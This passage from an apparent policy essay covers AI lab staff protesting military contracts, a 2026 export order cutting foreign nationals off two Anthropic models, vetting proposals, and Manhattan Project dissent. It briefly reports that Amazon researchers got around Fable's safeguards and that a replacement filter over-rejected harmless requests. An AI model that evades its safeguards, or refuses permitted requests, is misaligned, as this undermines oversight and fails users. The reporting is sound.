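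Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". Liguori also objected to Google's work for Israel. She told the BBC that her contract in principle forbade her ever to criticize Google and that colleagues feared retaliation. According to 王, Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

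These departures were spread over about five months, and Google could replace one person before the next left. There were fewer publicly known departures than the dozen or so resignations over Maven. Each brought some press coverage, but by June the contract was already in force.

Other DeepMind staff in Britain chose to organize instead. In early May they asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, which would make theirs the first union at a leading AI lab. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98 percent of the CWU's members at DeepMind had backed the move, but the lab's other employees had not voted. The staff wanted Google to do four things:

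- end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- set up an independent ethics body;
- let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

The campaign also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stay in their jobs but do no work on core products such as Gemini. Such a strike would target the work Google values most, and participants would lose less than if they resigned. One researcher described the purpose of staff pressure as "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that they stop being worthwhile, which closely matches the description of L in the earlier model.

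Google declined to recognize the unions in a letter of 19 May but agreed to talks through ACAS, a public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). British rules then gave the two sides 20 working days, which they could extend, before the unions could seek compulsory recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot that binds the employer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A CWU officer accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

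At the start of December, the vote had not yet taken place. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of London employees the union would represent at 1,200, slightly above earlier estimates of about 1,000. The organizers hoped that more than half would vote.

Even a clear victory might not give them a say over military contracts. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) quotes Google describing the request it had rejected as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Those are the subjects that compulsory recognition covers in British law, so Google would not have to negotiate about its customers. The right to refuse a project is the most promising of the four demands, because it concerns an employee's own duties and resembles the transfers that Microsoft offered in 2018. But Google could still give the work to someone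 else, perhaps in California, where the union would have no members.

### Why OpenAI's staff obtained more

More people protested at Google than at OpenAI, and they had two more months to do it. They still obtained less.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | February, amid intense press coverage | April, with much less scrutiny |
| How staff learned of it | Public announcement | Mostly from the press and each other |
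| Staff signatures | 93 on the joint letter by 28 February | 573 on the joint letter by 28 February; over 600 on the April letter |
| Customers | Boycotts of ChatGPT | No boycott on that scale |
| Domestic surveillance | Some contractual guarantee, in Bullock's reading | "Should not be used", without an enforceable duty |
| Safety filters | No published duty to adjust them | Google must help adjust them on request |
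| Change after protests | An apology and revised terms | None known |

If the number of objecting employees had decided the outcome, Google should have conceded more. This suggests that pressure from customers was the main cause of OpenAI's retreat, but doesn't prove it, because the companies differ in other ways. Google is much larger and earns most of its money from advertising, so a boycott of Gemini would have hurt it less than a boycott of ChatGPT hurt OpenAI.

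Secrecy also protected Google from a boycott. OpenAI announced its deal the day the dispute was leading the news and published some of the wording, so critics could examine it immediately. Google never announced its deal internally, and Nolan's source, a DeepMind researcher, said some colleagues had not even heard of the protest letter. By late April, several companies had accepted the clause. The researcher thought Google was hoping that people had moved on and would see such contracts as "the new normal".

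## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign person, including its own employees and customers, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Staff at OpenAI and Google had spent the spring deciding whether to object to military work, but Anthropic's foreign staff had no say in losing access to their employer's best models. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days.

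### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners to defend software against attack. Fable 5 was the public version, with extra safeguards to block dangerous hacking tasks. Anthropic released both on 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

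Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

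The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Anthropic needed a licence to export the models anywhere in the world or to transfer them to a foreign national inside the United States, and it faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed.

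Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. Some organizations kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that these included US security firms, but that a European agency lost its access.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Dario Amodei had dismissed the warning and refused to fix the flaw. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this suspicion with the company. It later tested Amazon's findings on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several less capable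 models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack.

Neither side described Anthropic's foreign staff as the problem. But The Information reported, according to Just Security, that officials had earlier raised the idea of barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, and that industry objections kept it out of an executive order in early June.

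Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also rejected harmless requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

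None of Anthropic's published commitments dealt with its foreign employees. Those employees regained access because the government stopped controlling the two models, and they have no assurance about the next model. The company warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

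### Inside the company

The New York Times, which saw messages in employee chats, gave the fullest account of the staff's reaction. Managers first told staff that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that someone had found a major vulnerability, according to longform.social's extract of *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). Six days after the order, the company's roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers. "Are we being bullied based on bad vibes?" one asked. According to NDTV's summary of the same report, another asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?"

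These messages are about the government's motives and the company's plan to sell shares. They contain almost nothing about research, and no employee has publicly described in detail how the order affected it. Axios reported that many foreign-born workers needed the models. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* says one scientist lost access because he is not American, but this is weak evidence of how much work stopped.

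The damage may have been limited, because the order lasted less than three weeks and staff could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. But the order came at a bad time for the people working on safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers protecting Fable against misuse for hacking. It then had to strengthen those safeguards quickly to satisfy the government, while the order barred its foreign staff from the model. Outsiders do not know how many of that team were foreign persons.

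The order amounted to a general shutdown for customers, but Anthropic could tell which of its employees were foreign nationals, because employers must check that the people they hire may work in the country. It could therefore presumably let American staff keep working on the models, so the order separated colleagues by immigration status.

### How the deemed-export rule works

The US government restricts exports of sensitive technology through the Export Administration Regulations. Most people think of an export as something that leaves the country. Under the deemed-export rule, a company can also export technology by showing it to a foreign colleague in the next office. The company has to work through four questions:

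1. Do the regulations control this technology or source code?
2. Would the company be releasing it, in the sense of revealing it to someone?
3. Is the recipient a foreign person?
4. Would the company need a licence to send it to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency?

Suppose an engineer at a San Francisco lab was born in India, became a Canadian citizen and now works in the United States on a temporary visa, which makes her a foreign person. If the lab shows her controlled source code, the law treats this as an export to Canada, which needs a licence far less often than an export to China. A colleague whose only citizenship is Chinese might need a licence to see the same code. Commerce's June order removed this difference by requiring a licence for every destination, so both engineers lost access at the same time.

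If the Canadian engineer gets a green card, she becomes a permanent resident and is no longer a foreign person, so showing her the code is no longer an export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter used the export regulations' definition of a foreign person, so permanent residents should have kept their access, although some news reports described the June order as limiting the models to US citizens.

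The green card still would not qualify her for a security clearance. Export law restricts the transfer of technology to other countries, and it treats sharing technology with a permanent resident as keeping it in the United States. A clearance depends on whether the government can trust a person with its secrets, and the government generally considers only citizens. Under a narrow exception, a non-citizen with a rare skill can get limited access to particular information. The engineer could therefore help train a lab's most advanced model but be unable to work on its classified version until she became a citizen, which usually takes at least five more years.

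### Whether using a model is an export

The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Many lawyers doubted that the order was lawful, mainly because they questioned whether anyone had released anything.

A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's source code, design or weights (the numbers it learned in training). Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, because such access did not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

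The rules on ordinary software make the order look even weaker. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from it. If a company may hand over object code despite that risk, it is hard to see why the regulations would bar it from letting someone ask a model questions.

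Commerce could answer that AI models are easier to copy through use than object code is. In distillation, a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs do this to Claude, which makes it awkward for the company to deny that access transfers technology. The strength of the comparison with object code depends on how much of a model's ability distillation can copy, which the courts have not considered.

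Another possible basis for control is that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as a weapon component. The company would clearly have released that information, because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without identifying any controlled item they might help make. It also cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, though the order applied to citizens of every country, including US allies.

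The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide whether they were lawful. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that the government had enormous power to treat AI models as national security assets but no coherent rules on when to use it.

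These objections protect customers better than they protect a lab's researchers. Even the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. The people who train and modify models often work with the weights directly, and some of them are among the hardest staff to replace. A court could rule that a foreign customer may chat with Claude and still let the government bar a foreign researcher from working on it.

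### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreign nationals around controlled technology for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written rules on which staff may reach the technology and how the employer screens them. Commerce expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, screening, training and the employer's own checks that the plan works. Just Security proposes that AI labs adopt the same system with one change. Where an aircraft maker can log who opened which drawing, a lab would log what its staff ask the models and what the models answer, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains.

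The problem is clearest in safety testing. Before releasing a model, a lab checks whether it would help someone make a chemical weapon. A researcher turns off the safeguards and asks the model how to make one. A correct, detailed answer may release controlled information to the researcher, and if the researcher is a foreign person, the lab may have made an illegal export.

Under the proposal, the amount of vetting would depend on how much damage a person could do:

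| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most jobs, with no access to sensitive systems | Check of immigration status and of government lists |
| Query unreleased models, or run weapons and hacking evaluations | Review of substantive contacts abroad |
| Move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, covering foreign influence, foreign preference and financial weakness |

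The term "substantive contacts" comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the separate rules on exporting weapons and military information. Such contacts include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties there. A person's nationality alone does not determine the result of that test.

Some employees would still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. They can attach conditions to the licence, such as following the control plan. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

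The arms-export rules are harsher because officials have a standing policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. A lab cannot always tell in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the ordinary rules or the arms rules. Just Security proposes keeping some employees out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, without barring them from models in general.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 300 are foreign persons, including 100 Chinese nationals. Forty of the staff run weapons evaluations, and 12 of those are foreign persons, including four Chinese nationals. An order like the one in June would cut off all 300 foreign persons from the model, and the lab would have to file a separate licence application for each of them to restore access. Under a control plan, the 12 who run weapons evaluations would go through a closer review and perhaps need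 licences, and the four Chinese nationals among them would have to move to other work.

The benefit depends on keeping the sensitive group small. As models improve, they will give expert answers on more subjects, and more jobs at a lab may involve answers that the government controls. If 400 of the 1,000 staff had such jobs, the plan would affect 120 foreign persons. The plan also would not have exempted Anthropic from the June order, which required a licence for everyone, however carefully the company had vetted them. The proposal therefore works only if the government agrees to regulate by risk.

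### Who does the vetting

A week before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had offered labs help with vetting their staff. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help protect the most advanced AI. The help could include sharing information on threats, improving data centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting". He did not specify whom the agencies would vet, what standard they would use, or whether a lab could keep someone the government distrusted.

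Labs have a reason to want the help because most leading ones are headquartered in California, where the law makes it hard for them to investigate employees in secret. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get that person's written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

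Just Security suggests two solutions. Federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation on access. Or Congress could override the California procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

Both would solve the secrecy problem by weakening a protection for employees. Vetters make mistakes, especially about people with common names or relatives abroad, and someone who never sees the report cannot correct it. A lab would also find it difficult to ignore a government recommendation, because it would get the blame if it kept an employee against official advice and a leak followed.

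Anthropic has particular reason to hesitate because the Pentagon, one of the agencies that would help with vetting, told a court in March that the company's Chinese employees added to the risk it posed. Help from a neutral agency could protect foreign staff by giving them an official approval that a later critic would find hard to dismiss. Help from an agency in a dispute with the lab would also be a source of pressure.

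### Security commitments meet the same limit

Many people who worry about advanced AI want labs to guard their models much more strictly. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and a lab that fears theft by a rival state may feel it has to race ahead. The SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for Security Level 5, which means protection against the most capable states. According to Just Security, the standard includes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat lab security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

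A lab that voluntarily adopted such a standard would have to restrict many of the same people as the June order. It could not credibly promise to keep its weights from Chinese intelligence while hundreds of lightly vetted employees could copy them. Some staff would fail the vetting, and others might refuse to answer detailed questions about their families and finances. A lab can therefore promise only as much security as its staff can qualify for and will accept, just as it can promise only the military work they will do.

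Strict vetting covers some people whom export law does not. An American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai is not a foreign person, so the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to her, but a review of foreign contacts would take her parents into account.

The proposed system would also hinder safety research. Researchers who study how a model works internally need access to its weights, and those who test for dangerous abilities need a model with its safeguards off. The system reserves its closest vetting for these kinds of access, and a small research team may depend on two or three people who cannot pass. The lab could build tools that let researchers run experiments on the weights without being able to copy them. That would keep more people eligible, but it would take engineering time and slow some experiments.

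Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that people who fear AI might welcome the June order because it could slow development. He thought they might include safety-minded employees at Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, compared the order to the pause that safety experts had long wanted. He argued that if the government applied the rule to every lab, developing the most advanced models might become unprofitable or even illegal, given how many foreigners work on them.

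That prediction assumed a general policy, which the government never adopted. Even if it had, a ban based on nationality would be a poor kind of pause, because it would stop some people from working on a model while others continued, and the people it stopped could include those making the model safer.

### The espionage case

The strongest recent evidence for closer vetting comes from OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had joined in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an encrypted recording device in an executive conference room. Staff found it on 30 September in a USB port behind a television. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, strategy and the company's dealings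 with governments, and the engineer was not authorized to attend them.

The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. No court had tested the allegations when prosecutors announced them. OpenAI fired him and said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the company had found no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. A later filing said he had a one-way ticket out of the country (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

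If the allegations are true, an insider at a leading lab tried to steal some of its most valuable secrets. But the June order would not have stopped him. Planting a microphone behind a television does not require access to Claude or GPT, and the room had no security camera when someone installed the device. Better physical security would have helped more than a rule about who may use a model. A review of his contacts might also have helped, but only if he had contacts investigators could find.

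Labs have been tightening their defences anyway. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. In its filing before its shares were listed, Anthropic warned that foreign states could pressure staff after they joined, and that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

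Any rule based on nationality misses spies who convincingly pose as Americans and citizens whom other states recruit with money or threats, while excluding honest researchers from countries such as India or France. Nationality is still some evidence of risk, because a government can put pressure on relatives at home. That is a reason to look more closely at someone with access to the weights, but a poor reason to bar an entire workforce from a model that millions of customers had been using the day before.

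### What exclusion might cost

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China. Just Security raises the same concern and cites recruitment programmes such as Qiming, through which Beijing seeks leading researchers, including some with no ties to China. If researchers do return, the United States will have reduced the risk of theft but given a rival their years of experience, which no export control can recover.

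No wave of departures is known to have followed the order, but the order is a weak test of Marcus's prediction because it lasted only 18 days. A researcher considering a move abroad would normally wait longer than that to see whether the rule was permanent. Most of the leading Chinese researchers tracked in earlier studies had stayed in the United States through years of worsening relations, but they could still do their work, which a lasting ban would have prevented.

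The order added to other obstacles for foreign workers. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B visa petitions. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026, and the administration appealed. The administration has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Google and Meta has asked it to drop the proposal. Fees of that size are small for a lab that pays its engineers more than half a million dollars a year. Losing access to the lab's best model gives a researcher a much stronger reason to leave or not to come at all.

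Staff who stay may also find ways around a broad ban. One interviewee in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that blunt restrictions could "fracture teams, and push workarounds into less transparent channels". For example, an American engineer who wants help from a foreign colleague might paste a model's answer into a message. Under the June order, that could have put both of them at risk, and the lab's security team would have found it harder to notice than an ordinary logged query.

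## Scientists' dissent inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Well over 600,000 people worked on it, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*. Many of its leading scientists had joined to make sure Nazi Germany did not get the bomb first. As Germany's defeat removed that reason, one physicist left, a committee of seven wrote a report, and about 150 people signed petitions, but none of them changed how the government used the bomb.

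### Refugees, doubts and clearances

The project relied heavily on scientists who had fled fascism. At the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago, Enrico Fermi, from Italy, supervised the building of the first reactor. Eugene Wigner, from Hungary, led the design of the reactors that later made plutonium (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016, *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*). Leo Szilard, also from Hungary, had drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take atomic energy seriously.

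Officials hesitated to trust foreign-born scientists. *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), describes how the government treated Fermi, who was an Italian citizen until 1944. In 1941 Fermi and Szilard could travel only on 90-day permits that named the cities they might visit. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw much of the country's wartime research, at first withheld information from Fermi because he did not know what the Army would think. Bush later used Fermi's case to argue that the bomb project needed its own security system, and Fermi got full clearance around the end of 1942. Wellerstein doubts that the project would have succeeded without its German, Hungarian and Italian scientists.

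Security officers distrusted the past political associations of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. According to Groves in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, they reported that they "could not and would not clear him". Groves read the evidence himself and, on 20 July 1943, ordered the clearance "irrespective of the information which you have", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

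Who was eligible to work on the project thus depended on how badly officials needed them, and officials could reverse their judgment once the need passed. In November 1946 Groves warned David Lilienthal, the civilian official taking over from him, that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt" about their loyalty. He now saw no reason why they could not "be eliminated". *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) treats the letter largely as an attempt to avoid blame if one of them caused trouble.

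### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. He had joined to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb. By his own account, he was shocked in March when Groves said over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, he asked to leave (Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*).

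The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted them, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The New York Review of Books reported that security officials had threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues the truth. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and the United States did not let him return until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

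The project could manage without one physicist. His resignation might have mattered more if his colleagues had known his reasons and considered following him, but he was under orders not to tell them. The public apparently first learned his reasons in 1985, when he published his account.

Rotblat's departure is a less clear example of resignation on principle than it first appears. Andrew Brown, his biographer, argues that he was partly pushed out. The British and Americans were quarrelling over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and the head of the British team could ease matters by removing everyone who was not British. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of his story. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, nevertheless calls the true circumstances "no less noble". The evidence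 that Rotblat was ordered to keep silent also comes mainly from him.

Rotblat later asked why other scientists who had feared a German bomb stayed on the project. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it was used.

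### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 the Met Lab had finished its main tasks, and some of its scientists turned to the bomb's political consequences. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the military should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, briefed his staff the next day. A committee chaired by James Franck, a refugee from Germany, completed its reply on 11 June, ten days after the Interim Committee had reached its conclusion.

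*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mostly from the risk of an arms race. The committee expected Soviet scientists to work out how to build a bomb within a few years, whatever the United States kept secret, and concluded that only an international agreement could protect American cities. But it thought other countries would hardly trust a nation that proposed abolishing the weapon after building it secretly and using it without warning. The committee wanted the bomb demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance. The military might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved.

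The committee also argued that even if an agreement was hopeless, the United States would do better to wait and extend its lead, because using the bomb would start the arms race at once. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Compton sent the report to Stimson, who asked a Scientific Panel for its view. The panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who ran a laboratory at Berkeley. On 16 June they replied that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

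Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to America's allies to prepare for arms control, whereas the panel considered a different question, whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The panel had good reasons to doubt that it would. Von Hippel and Yoshida calculate that the flash of a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded within seconds, with few officials watching and no lasting damage to show the others.

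### Szilard's petition

Szilard, who had helped to write the Franck Report, then addressed a moral appeal to President Truman. He toned down his first draft to attract more signatures. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

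Seventy people at the Met Lab signed Szilard's petition, from Wigner and the director of the biology division to junior chemists and research assistants. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, at least 67 signed a version that called for demonstrating the bomb before using it. Howard Gest, a young chemist who signed at Oak Ridge, later searched the archives to find out what had happened to the petition and counted about 152 signers of three versions (Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*).

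Military authorities stopped the petition from circulating further at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). It never circulated at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, who had a copy, later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. According to Gest, the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

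Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. On 19 July he gave the signed sheets to Compton, who passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the project's district. Nichols sent them to Groves on 25 July, and Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman was still in Germany at the Potsdam conference. Stimson's assistant put the petition in a secret file, and Truman never saw it.

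In a memorandum the following year, a War Department officer gave three reasons why the petition went no further: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country. The second reason is weak, because the panel had rejected the dissenters' position and none of its members had signed the petition.

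Truman would probably have rejected the petition anyway. He later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Gest never seriously believed the petition could do more than influence the choice of targets. The signers asked Truman for restraint but did not threaten to stop work, so he could have refused them without disrupting the project.

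Groves still took the dissent seriously. On 4 July, while Szilard was gathering signatures, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser looking for evidence that Szilard had disclosed secrets, but found nothing he could use. Officials later drew up lists that marked each Chicago signer as "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used these lists to retaliate. The lists do not prove this, but few of the signers kept working on nuclear weapons after the war. The museum attributes this partly to refused clearances and partly to the signers' own objections.

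When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the bombings, Groves had it classified again. An officer suggested to Szilard that readers of the petition might conclude there had been dissension inside the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958.

### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Met Lab's scientists. Daniels reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled (*Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, 1945).

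| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese representatives, then give another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
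| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. He had already cited the poll to Groves as evidence that well-informed scientists did not support Szilard. In 1960 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender. Gest considers the magazine's reading correct.

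Both sums include the 69 people who chose a "military demonstration in Japan", a phrase the ballot did not define. Some may have pictured an explosion over an empty forest, and others the destruction of a naval base. A voter could even have regarded Hiroshima as the demonstration and the three days before the bombing of Nagasaki as Japan's chance to surrender. It is clearer that 85 percent chose something other than the most effective immediate military use, but only 13 percent wanted to rule out using the bomb in the war.

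### What secrecy and the war prevented

Groves compartmentalized the project. Supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The history *The Manhattan Project* records that many employees learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. These employees could not have objected to building the bomb before it was used.

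Those who did know had trouble organizing. Scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work with one another because Oppenheimer insisted on it, but Groves isolated the laboratory from the other sites. Shortly before the first test, the authorities banned telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge. The Franck Report carried a warning that unauthorized disclosure would break the Espionage Act, so its writers could not appeal to newspapers, voters or Congress.

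The secrecy was far from perfect. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorized disclosures. But before August 1945 there was no public debate about using the bomb.

Timing also reduced the scientists' leverage. Dissent was strongest at the Met Lab in Chicago, where the main work was over, and weakest at Los Alamos, where scientists were still finishing the bombs. A strike at the Met Lab in July 1945 would hardly have delayed the attack. AI companies depend on their researchers for longer, because they keep improving their models after the first release.

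The war further weakens the comparison with an AI lab. A scientist who refused to work could expect little sympathy from people with relatives at the front. Groves could also punish people in ways no company can. When he suspected Rossi Lomanitz, one of Oppenheimer's students, of disloyalty, he ended Lomanitz's draft exemption and had him sent to the Pacific (Wellerstein, 2013, *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*). Objectors had no commercial rival to hire them, as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023, because the government was the only employer in the country building a bomb. The project also had no customers to boycott it and no shares to lose value.

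### The scientists' movement of 1945–46

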